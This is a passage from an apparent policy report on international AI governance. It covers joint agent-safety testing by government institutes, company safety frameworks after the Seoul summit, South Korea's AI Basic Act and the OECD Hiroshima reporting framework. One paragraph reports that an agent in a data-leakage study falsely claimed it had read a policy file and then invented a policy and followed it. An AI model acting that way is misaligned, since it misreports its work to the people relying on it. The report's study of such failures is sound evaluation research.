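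The two institutes agreed on eleven scenarios and on the criteria for a correct and safe result, but each built its own testing environment. The environments differed, for example, in how the agent talked to the simulated user. Each institute ran every scenario ten times on three models, for a total of 660 runs.

| | Fully correct and safe: Singapore | Fully correct and safe: South Korea | Safety checks never reached: Singapore | Safety checks never reached: South Korea |
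|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 39.4% | 8.2% | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| Model B | 13.6% | 2.9% | 12.1% | 18.3% |
| Model C | 2.1% | 0% | 26.0% | 82.0% |

Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to compare products, but the absolute scores were much less consistent. Model A succeeded almost five times as often in Singapore as in South Korea, a gap the institutes attribute to differences in their set-ups. A buyer could not rely on either figure alone to judge how often the agent would leak data.

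The last two columns show why a weak agent can look safe. For example, a check on whether an email contains medical details applies only if the agent sends the email. In South Korea's runs, Model C met 59.6 percent of the safety criteria that applied, and the more capable Model B met 59.5 percent. But Model C rarely got far enough to do harm, and its figure is based on only 47 checks, compared with 365 for Model B.

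*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) tested three agents on twelve tasks and found that none was fully correct and safe in every scenario. One agent could not open the company's data-sharing policy, but it reported that it had read the file, then made up a policy and followed that. The study is good evidence that two middle powers can do useful joint work without a larger partner.

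### From joint tests to written guidance

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement on automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model grades the answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them. Evaluators should:

- decide what they are testing for before they start;
- publish enough about their methods for others to repeat the work;
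- choose settings that suit the purpose, such as finding a model's best performance or its typical performance;
- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- state the uncertainty and make tests resemble real use;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Several of these points address problems that arose in the joint exercises. Under the advice on settings, for instance, the three teams in the pilot would have had to state which kind of performance they wanted to measure on SQuAD2.0. But a government could accept all eight points without testing any models, and the list sets no threshold for danger.

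The members had not settled whether every test needs a theory of how a capability could lead to harm, what evaluators with limited money should test first, or how much to publish about dangerous capabilities. They also disagreed about how flexible report templates should be, and did not yet know how best to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it.

More detailed guidance followed in July 2026, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul. The network's *Best Practice* is for independent evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It recommends dividing the questions into three sets: a handful for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent for improving the prompts, and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. With 200 questions, the sets might contain 4, 146 and 50. Evaluators who improve a prompt on the same questions they use for the final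 score tend to overstate the model's ability. The network also advises evaluators to compare AI judges with human reviewers, keep full logs, and report any sign that a model has detected that it is being tested.

The guidance leaves out much of what matters most for safety: agents, attempts to break safeguards, models' behavioural tendencies, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task such as making a weapon. It also gives no advice on interpreting results. The members had reason to begin with automated benchmarks, which are cheap and likely to be a new evaluator's first tests. The AI Security Institute reports that the members plan to work on agents next. The Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes have each published a paper on one of the open questions.

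### When the Americans took part

The American institute is on record as running a model in only one joint exercise, the November 2024 pilot. In February 2025, three weeks after the change of administration, the network credited it with comments and analysis on cybersecurity. The participant lists in the full report on languages and in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) do not include the United States. Neither does the department's list for the July exercise, in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), nor does any other published list.

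The Americans then returned as hosts when CAISI held the San Diego meeting in December 2025, where the members worked out their points of agreement. NIST said the result reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. The July 2026 guidance builds mainly on a NIST draft and refers readers to a joint British and American paper on analysing logs.

American experts may therefore have influenced the guidance more than experts from most other members did, though they took no part in the later joint testing. This fits the US government's preference for spreading its own technical standards. It is less clear whether the Americans would refuse to test with the other members today, because they have had no recent chance to do so. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for joint exercises by the whole network after July 2025 and found none (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

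### Methods without access or authority

Sceptics can argue that the network has avoided the difficult part of AI testing. A common method does not give an institute the right to examine a model before its release, or the power to delay the release if the results are bad. The models the network has named were all available to download, so the testers did not need anyone's permission. Since the pilot, the network has also published scores without naming the models, which spares developers embarrassment.

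Adan and colleagues make a related criticism of relations within the network. They coded each institute's role in the three exercises and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise. Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them with its own methods, even though the AI judges were especially unreliable in Kiswahili. There is no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise, so it may have gained little ability to repeat the tests alone.

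There is no record of Canada running a model either, so poverty does not fully explain this. The two countries may have preferred to specialise in translation and analysis, and the published reports may leave out some of their work. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. That would cost more, but more countries could still test models if the leading institutes lost interest.

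Defenders of the network can reply that access is little use without a sound method. In the pilot, Singapore had the complete model and still reported almost three times too many errors. A regulator that acted on such a result would probably lose in court or punish the wrong company. Common methods may also gain legal weight through other rules. The EU's code of practice, for example, calls for evaluations that others can reproduce and that hold up outside the laboratory, and the network's guidance can help evaluators meet that standard. If anyone can download a model, an institute can investigate it without asking the developer.

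This reply is convincing about the order of work but not about the outcome, because better methods would make a regulator's job easier without causing one to be created. The most capable models are mostly closed. Institutes in middle powers usually get access to them before release only if the developer agrees, and the network's published work does not change that.

### How the network fares on the five tests

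The network easily meets the criterion of recurrence. It has held meetings in San Francisco, Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul, and the leading role has passed from the United States to Britain. Joint testing is less certain to continue than the meetings, since the network as a whole published three exercises in nine months and has published none since. The members may have turned to writing guidance instead, but guidance on agents will need to be based on new experiments.

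The joint testing has produced several usable products. Singapore added the language prompts and scoring methods to Moonshot, its free testing software, and published its tasks for the data-leakage study. Anyone can also download Inspect, the British equivalent. The clearest case of later use is the study by Singapore and South Korea, which grew out of the agent exercise, but both countries are members. Evidence that outside evaluators follow the guidance is still lacking, though the guidance has been available only since July 2026.

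Working together has led directly to modest improvements in how the institutes test. After the pilot they agreed on prompts in advance, and after the language exercise they added a second AI judge and kept the AI judges' verdicts off the main sheet that human reviewers filled in, so the verdicts would not sway them. No developer has publicly changed a model or delayed a release because of a joint exercise.

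Members check one another's work unusually well. The pilot revealed Singapore's faulty settings, and in the agent exercise Australia, Japan and South Korea reviewed Singapore's judgements of the English results. But nobody checks whether institutes or private evaluators follow the agreed practices when they work alone.

The best evidence on whether joint testing can work without a great power is the agent exercise, which nine members completed without the United States. Joint testing evidently depended less on Washington than the network's origins suggested. However, the members have not had to work entirely without American staff, drafts and meetings, and the United States was still in the network when they changed its name. China has never been a member, so the network provides no evidence on whether Chinese and American government testers could work together.

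## South Korea: from company promises to binding law

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where AI companies promised to set limits on the risks they would accept from their models. In January 2026, a South Korean AI law took effect that imposes duties on the developers of the most powerful models. If summit promises become law, the evidence should be easiest to find in South Korea, because it hosted the summit and then legislated.

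### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined in February 2025, days before the Paris summit. They were Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025).

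The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains three promises that outsiders can compare with later conduct:

- Thresholds. Each company would decide at what point a severe risk became intolerable, explain how it had chosen that point, and give specific examples.
- Stopping. A company would go on with a model only if the remaining risk stayed below its threshold. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy the model at all.
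- Publication. Each company would publish a safety framework by the Paris summit and report on how it was applying it. It could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

Most of the frameworks that followed rely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability. Microsoft, for example, rates risks as low, medium, high or critical. It can release a low- or medium-risk model under its ordinary rules, but a higher rating requires further review and stronger safeguards.

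The companies could choose their own thresholds, so two of them could keep the same promise while accepting very different levels of danger. Ministers at the summit wanted to narrow this gap, and 27 countries and the EU aimed to develop shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit, according to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields. The group included the United States and Britain but not China. The Paris statement contained no such thresholds. In August 2026 Schwab and colleagues examined 127 AI prohibitions in twenty middle-power jurisdictions and found none that took effect at a defined level of capability.

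The host governments did not appoint anyone to check whether companies kept their commitments, and there was no complaints procedure or penalty. Under the text, companies would share more detail with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, "as appropriate", and would explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". The UK government kept the list of signatories on its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which it last updated when the four new companies joined.

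The hosts already had reason to doubt that companies would keep voluntary promises. Four major developers had agreed at the British summit of 2023 to let the government test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The British technology department said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when the magazine asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

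### Who published a framework

Twelve of the twenty companies have published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models.

| | Published a framework | Had not published one |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
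| Joined by February 2025 | Magic, Nvidia | MiniMax, 01.AI |

IBM and Samsung only partly kept their promises. IBM summarised its existing practices but did not include a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Of the two companies from South Korea, the host country, only Naver fully kept its promise.

The Chinese signatories did worst at publishing frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three had done so, though five companies from elsewhere had not either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed Zhipu's framework as published, but the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found none eight months later. METR's list agrees with the later finding, so the earlier entry was probably a mistake.

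Several companies also missed the deadline or met it only in part. On 19 February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, announced that most of the original sixteen had not fulfilled every part of the promise and named Mistral, Meta and xAI. Meta and xAI now have frameworks, but Mistral still had none in July 2026.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies before the summit, so their frameworks did not result from it. By the measure of depth that Downs and colleagues proposed for treaties, signing changed little for them. Any effect of the summit would be on the other nine companies, seven of which signed originally and two of which joined later. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) dates more than half of the frameworks to 2025, the year of the deadline. Competition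 or the prospect of regulation might have led some of the nine to publish anyway, but the timing makes it likely that the summit at least sped them up.

### What the frameworks commit companies to do

A company can publish a framework without limiting itself much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), produced for the French organisation SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

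A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore does not come from immature science. The difference was greatest in governance, where the combined best practices scored 75 percent and the median company 20 percent. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

The scores on risk tolerance are the most relevant to the Seoul commitments, in which the companies agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, so an outsider often could not tell whether they had broken their promise.

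These figures have limits. SaferAI built on its own earlier proposal for how companies should manage risk, and the study measured only documents, so a company might act more or less carefully than its framework requires. Low scores are also unsurprising in a field that has had only a few years to develop its methods. But the vagueness is a problem even for a careful company, because it cannot prove that it is keeping its commitments.

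Companies also kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. They did best on watermarks and other ways to trace content, and worst on protecting model weights from theft. Mengesha notes that the frameworks also deal with each hazard separately and inside one company, with no plan for an accident that crosses those boundaries, such as a cyberattack that disables safety controls in a biology laboratory.

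### The retreat from stopping

By the summer of 2026, four leading developers had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute, which had seven experts grade the companies. Anthropic had replaced a unilateral commitment with one to consider pausing, depending partly on its competitors. OpenAI had left room to adjust its requirements if rivals released dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. The reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped its pause commitment and that Meta had also retreated. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, but Stelling and colleagues had independently found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification.

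The Seoul text allowed companies to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained their reasons publicly. Stelling and colleagues recommend change logs for this, because without them outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment.

The companies promised not to deploy an intolerably risky model, and the promise has no exception for competition, which they knew about when they signed. There is still a serious argument for making a pause depend on competitors. A cautious company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less cautious one, which may leave the public less safe.

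Conditional promises also depend on good information. Suppose two developers each agree to hold back a dangerous model unless the other releases one, and in each round each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the other has done so. The chance that both are still holding back after ten rounds is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 percent. If better monitoring cut the error rate to 1 percent, that chance would rise to 82 percent. Independent checking is therefore more valuable when promises are conditional, but Seoul did not provide it.

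The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind support a pause in principle, if companies in several countries, including China, stop together on terms that others can verify. No single company can arrange that, which gives conveners an opening. But the companies have not defined what would start or end such a pause, or who would decide, so a convener would have to begin with those questions.

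### South Korea's later convening

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists only the EU and ten countries, including the United States, as backing the leaders' declaration at Seoul. South Korea later raised AI at larger forums that included China.

South Korea held the monthly rotating presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2025, and President Lee Jae-myung chaired an open debate on AI and international security. At the debate, Kratsios announced that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. The presidency let South Korea choose the subject and bring the United States and China into the discussion, but the debate produced no agreement on how to govern AI.

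South Korea had more success a few weeks later in Gyeongju, where it hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation leaders' meeting. The 21 member economies, including the United States and China, adopted a voluntary AI initiative for 2026 to 2030 that mostly concerns innovation, skills and investment in infrastructure. Agreement between the two powers was a diplomatic achievement, especially so soon after the argument in New York. The initiative has a wider group of supporters than the Seoul promises but sets lower expectations for developers, with nothing comparable on thresholds or stopping.

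South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research institute, continues the technical side of the Seoul agenda. It belongs to the network of institutes and has worked with its Singaporean counterpart to test AI agents. Like every other national institute in the survey by Schwab and colleagues, it has no enforcement powers, so it cannot order a developer to fix a fault it finds in a model.

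### The AI Basic Act

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the summit. The act took effect on 22 January 2026 with an Enforcement Decree that supplies the technical details. Much of it promotes the AI industry or regulates ordinary uses. For example, companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and have extra duties for "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care.

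A separate set of duties applies to high-performance models. Schwab and colleagues explain that a model must meet three conditions at once:

1. Its training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.
2. It uses state-of-the-art technology.
3. It could cause sufficiently severe harm.

The EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of the South Korean threshold, and a developer can contest that presumption. In South Korea, exceeding the threshold is never enough by itself to put a model in the regulated class. A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations could fall outside the class because its technology was no longer advanced. An unusually efficient model trained with slightly less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would also fall outside, however dangerous it was.

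Companies responsible for a model in the class must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, run a system for managing safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. This last requirement is uncommon. Schwab and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions in their sample require anyone to share the results with a named authority.

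By this definition of a middle power, no company based in South Korea had trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations by 30 July 2026. The duties on high-performance models therefore applied, if at all, only to foreign developers. This spares domestic companies the cost of compliance, but the ministry must enforce the rules against companies whose models and staff are mostly abroad.

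The penalties are light, with a maximum administrative fine of 30 million won (about $20,000). A company can be fined for disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation, for failing to tell users about generative AI, or, if it is a large foreign company, for not appointing a representative in South Korea. A company earning $1 million a day from a model would cover the maximum fine in about half an hour. In prisoner's dilemma terms, the fine would add little to the cost of cheating even if detection were certain, so the law depends more on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year, so it will not impose fines until January 2027 at the earliest.

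The Act creates no channel for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The closest equivalent is a set of voluntary guidelines under which financial companies should tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident might threaten the wider system. This applies even if there is only a warning that such an incident may happen, so the guidelines go further on near misses than the EU's code of practice. But they set no deadline in hours or days and no consequence for failing to report, and they do not apply to the company that built the model. A draft rule under the Act was out for consultation in the summer of 2026 and could fill part of the gap.

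### What can be traced to Seoul

The Act and the Seoul commitments both cover the most capable models, require developers to assess risks across a model's life, and expect them to reduce the risks they find. South Korea had helped negotiate the commitments, and the National Assembly voted on the Act while the summit was still recent, so the country's officials probably drew on that experience.

The differences suggest that the Seoul commitments were not the main source of the South Korean Act. The companies' thresholds mark a level of risk at which they should stop, whereas the Act's threshold determines which models its duties apply to. That threshold is based on an amount of computing, as in the EU's AI Act, which was finished earlier in 2024. The Seoul text mentions no such amount. South Korean legislators had also debated AI bills for several years before the summit.

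The Act omits the most demanding promise, to abandon a model if its risks stay too high, and does not require companies to publish a safety framework. Its wording concerns harm to infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. According to Schwab and colleagues, it does not name catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons or loss of control.

Britain co-hosted the same summit, but Schwab and colleagues found no binding provision there that imposed a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. The twelve binding provisions they did find were in laws on online safety and crime. *Middle Powers in Global AI Governance* (2026), a conference paper on the two countries, attributes their different approaches to domestic preferences and to how each hedges between the major powers. Hosting a summit does not by itself lead to legislation. South Korea already wanted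 a general AI law, and the summit may have influenced one part of it.

Rules outside South Korea build more clearly on the Seoul promises. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice must give their frameworks to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Mistral has signed the code, so it now has a second obligation to produce the document it promised in Seoul.

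The summit may not have caused either law, since both California and the EU were already working on AI safety rules. But voluntary frameworks gave legislators a document to require, much as defenders of convening predicted. The sceptics' prediction about depth has also held up fairly well. California now requires companies to publish their frameworks, a fairly easy step, while the companies have been weakening their promise to stop. The EU's code is a partial exception, since its signatories agree not to proceed when a model's risks are unacceptable. But it binds only those signatories, and Meta declined to sign.

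### South Korea among twenty jurisdictions

The survey by Schwab and colleagues makes it possible to judge whether South Korea is typical. Five researchers searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, or if it addressed a risk specific to such AI. They then looked for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. If a completed search found no provision, they recorded it as absent, so that readers could distinguish a missing rule from an unfinished search.

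The paper identifies 382 provisions in 101 documents. Of the provisions, 85 (22 percent) are in binding law, including 44 from the EU and Brazil combined, 12 from Britain and 8 from South Korea. Coverage is much more common than binding law, whether the number of jurisdictions that cover at least three of the four areas is 16, as in the paper's abstract, or 15, as in its conclusion.

Evaluation is the clearest example. Of the 136 provisions the researchers found on it, six were in binding law. They conclude that only the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated, but elsewhere they count Article 30 of the South Korean Act as a binding evaluation provision for developers. Article 30 mainly promotes safety certification and asks companies to try to obtain it, so the conclusion about the EU is defensible. South Korea still comes closer to requiring evaluation than any other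 non-EU country in the sample.

Singapore, Canada, India and Japan have relied much more on guidance and voluntary participation:

| | Areas covered, of four | Binding provisions | Main approach to evaluating models | Reporting of serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 4 | 8 | Risk-management duties; certification | Voluntary, financial companies only |
| Singapore | 4 | A few | Government publishes methods | Proposed, threshold undefined |
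| Canada | 3 | A few | Government institute, by agreement | None |
| India | 4 | 1 | Government publishes methods | Mostly through existing channels |
| Japan | 4 | None | Government institute; purchasing rules | Within government and its suppliers |

Singapore has 27 provisions in 13 documents, more than South Korea, and its testing guides name specific technical attacks. But none of its evaluation guidance is binding. Its framework for generative AI recommends that companies report serious incidents but sets no threshold for what counts as serious.

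India has five provisions on reporting, tied with the EU for the most of any jurisdiction. Three of them use existing channels, including one for cyber incidents with a six-hour deadline. None of the five applies to model developers. India also deliberately separates reporting from punishment, hoping that companies will admit problems sooner. Its approach may produce more reports than South Korea's, though a developer could still choose not to report.

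An expert whom the researchers interviewed thought Canada's voluntary code had little weight because the main frontier developers had not signed it. Canada is expanding its evaluation institute but does not require incident reporting, which would give the institute information.

The number of binding provisions is an imperfect measure of how much a country's rules change company behaviour. Japan has no binding provisions, but an interviewee explained that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The government can also refuse to buy from a supplier that does not comply. A Japanese guideline might therefore change more behaviour than a South Korean law with a $20,000 fine.

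The survey has other limitations. It covers jurisdictions chosen for variety, so its percentages do not describe middle powers in general. It relied on AI-assisted translation for South Korean documents, with checks by other means, and did not study compliance with the rules. Its categories also draw on the EU's AI Act, which helps the EU score well.

Even so, the survey gives Leicht's argument considerable support. Most of the provisions concern how people and institutions use AI, which is where he thinks middle powers should concentrate. South Korea's law is unusual because it also applies to model developers. The bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would go further, but none has passed. Two Chilean experts told the researchers that their country's bill was unlikely to advance in its present form.

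### How South Korea's record fares on the five tests

The company commitments attracted four more signatories before the Paris summit but had no secretariat or review schedule to sustain them. Companies kept revising their frameworks after the hosts had turned to other matters, although some revisions made the frameworks weaker. South Korea has continued its own work through its institute and its diplomacy.

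The safety framework is the summit's most useful product. Two years on, twelve companies have published one, and Californian and European rules refer to such documents. METR, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute can compare companies because the frameworks are public.

These measures have had a limited effect on companies' conduct. Nine companies published frameworks they did not have before Seoul, and some probably created internal procedures to match. There is no public case of a developer abandoning a model because it crossed a threshold promised in Seoul, and the retreat from unilateral pauses makes such a case less likely. Because the Act has a grace period and small fines, any early change in behaviour it brings will come mainly from companies that choose to comply.

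Non-profit organisations have done nearly all the work of checking whether companies kept the Seoul promises. They found the missing frameworks and the weakened pledges, but they depend on what companies publish or tell them. Anthropic and Meta, for example, told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that they had substantially implemented their frameworks, but the institute could not independently verify such claims. The South Korean science ministry can demand information from developers under the Act, so it could check their conduct more thoroughly than any of these groups.

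The commitments survived the American change of course because companies, not governments, had made them. Most of the companies that published frameworks are American, and several did so after the new administration took office. None of the three Chinese signatories published one. The Act can remain in force without American or Chinese consent, but South Korea has yet to show that it can enforce the law against a leading developer from either country.

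## The OECD reporting framework: voluntary disclosure by AI developers

The safety frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit have no common format, which makes them hard to compare. The OECD reporting framework is a questionnaire in which AI developers and other organisations describe how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. Organisations make no new commitments by answering, so the framework's value depends on whether disclosure informs anyone or changes what companies do.

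### From Hiroshima to a questionnaire

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023 and issued the Hiroshima code on 30 October. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, summarises the code's eleven actions for developers:

1. identify risks;
2. monitor weaknesses after deployment;
3. report publicly;
4. share information;
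5. govern and manage risk inside the organisation;
6. secure systems;
7. make AI-generated content traceable;
8. research safety;
9. apply AI to global challenges;
10. develop technical standards;
11. safeguard input data.

The leaders' statement, G7 (2023), also told ministers to work with the OECD and to consult developing economies.

Italy took over the G7 presidency in 2024, and in March G7 ministers meeting in Trento asked the OECD for a way to monitor how developers applied the code. The G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) describes a trial from 9 July to 6 September, in which 20 organisations from 10 countries tested a draft questionnaire. They included developers, start-ups, research institutions and firms that audit AI. The Italian presidency then wanted the OECD to remove overlaps with other reporting schemes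 and build an online form. The OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit.

### Convening with the United States in the room

Japan's role is a good example of middle-power convening. It set the G7's agenda for a year, and OECD staff then continued the project under the Italian, Canadian and French presidencies.

The description fits imperfectly because the United States belongs to both the G7 and the OECD, and it agreed to the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) code in 2023. Companies, many of them American, also supplied much of the expertise. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 organisations that helped shape the questionnaire, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Japan persuaded a group that already included the United States to adopt a common procedure, which is easier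 than building a coalition without it and probably helps explain why American developers took part.

The G7 supported the framework even after the United States became hostile to global AI governance. According to CAIDP, G7 ministers meeting in Canada in December 2025 acknowledged the framework's role in building users' trust and asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand. Under the usual rotation, the United States will hold the G7 presidency in 2027, which would give it control of the group's agenda for the first time since the process began.

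### How reporting works

An organisation can report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so Chinese developers cannot take part. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that the rule also excluded organisations from 13 countries whose governments formally support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati signatories of the Seoul commitments, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, were therefore ineligible.

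The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks, managing them, transparency about AI systems, governance and incidents, labelling AI content, safety research, and wider human interests. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* ties each section to actions in the code. The section on identifying risks, for example, covers actions 1, 4, 6 and 10. Most of the questions were open-ended. None concerned the level of risk at which a company would stop developing a model, a subject the Seoul commitments do cover.

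According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, participating organisations must answer every question, attest that their answers are accurate, and report at least once every twelve months. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, no answer is missing and the links work. They do not assess or verify the substance of the answers, and they warn that listing an organisation does not mean the OECD endorses it or certifies its compliance.

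The OECD can remove an organisation that stops reporting, gives false information or acts in a way that contradicts its report. But the OECD does not look for false statements itself, so it would probably have to learn of them from a journalist, a researcher or an employee of the company.

### Who reported and who stayed out

The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the 19 organisations that reported in the first round in April 2025. One more reported in May, four in October and November, and the Indian company Infosys on 29 December. The total was still 25 in early May 2026. By 30 November 2026, the OECD's list had grown to 60 reports from 44 organisations, and 31 of the 35 new reports were dated 2 October.

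The OECD's September 2025 study covers 20 reports. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives the number as 25, but 20 must be correct, because only 20 reports had appeared when the study came out. The total at the end of that year was 25.

The table shows the record of the best-known eligible developers up to 30 November 2026. The page counts come from an appendix by Bogen and colleagues.

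| | First report | Pages | Reported in 2026 | Helped shape the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2025 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | April 2025 | 28 | Apparently | Yes |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | October 2025 | 23 | No | Yes |
| Cohere | October 2026 | – | Yes | No |
| Meta | None | – | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | None | – | No | Yes |
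| xAI | None | – | No | No |

Amazon had promised to join the first round, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, but it reported six months after the deadline. Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, 16 reported again in 2026. By the end of November, the other nine, including Amazon and the Japanese company SoftBank, had not updated their reports for more than a year, though the old reports were still on the list.

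The Future of Life Institute gave three developers failing grades for safety in July 2026: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. None of them has reported under the OECD framework. DeepSeek is ineligible, but xAI and Mistral could have taken part. The framework therefore lacks reports from the developers that outsiders most need information about.

Economic theory gives a reason to expect wider participation. Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers see a score only if the developer publishes proof of it. If nobody publishes, customers assume each developer scores 50, the average. Every developer above 50 then gains by publishing. The silent ones now average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until almost everyone has published.

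Voluntary disclosure works only if customers can trust what developers publish and notice which developers don't report. The OECD's reports do not meet the first condition, because a developer with poor practices can describe itself in the same words as one with good practices. The second condition also looks doubtful. Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people through AI mailing lists and professional networks, and about half knew of the framework but not in any detail. Ordinary customers presumably know less. A developer such as xAI therefore loses little by not taking part.

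### What readers found in the reports

Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025), in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD. Larger developers tended to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and informed clients through contracts, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). Many organisations described increasingly sophisticated methods, such as adversarial testing and using AI tools to study how models behave.

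In its announcement of the study, the OECD (2025) concluded that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. Nobody had verified the developers' answers, so the study could establish only that they reported such steps, though the conclusion may well be true.

In an MLex commentary, *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, Hersey (2025) noted that the reports varied widely, partly because the form was so unstructured, and that organisations emphasised the influence of EU legislation on how they govern AI. If they are right about that influence, some of the reported practices owe more to binding European law than to the Hiroshima code.

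Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 reports and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed it with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. The reports described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, so readers could not tell how well the tests worked. Some of the most closely watched developers gave less detail than smaller firms and referred readers to documents they had written for other purposes.

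Google, Microsoft and Amazon all submitted reports, and all three are donors to Brookings, one of the two organisations behind this evaluation. One of its authors had also moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it was published. These ties make the evaluation's criticisms more convincing, but its praise for the framework's value to companies deserves a little more caution.

### One question, two answers

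The first question was how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". OpenAI and Anthropic answered it very differently in their reports, both titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) and published on the same day.

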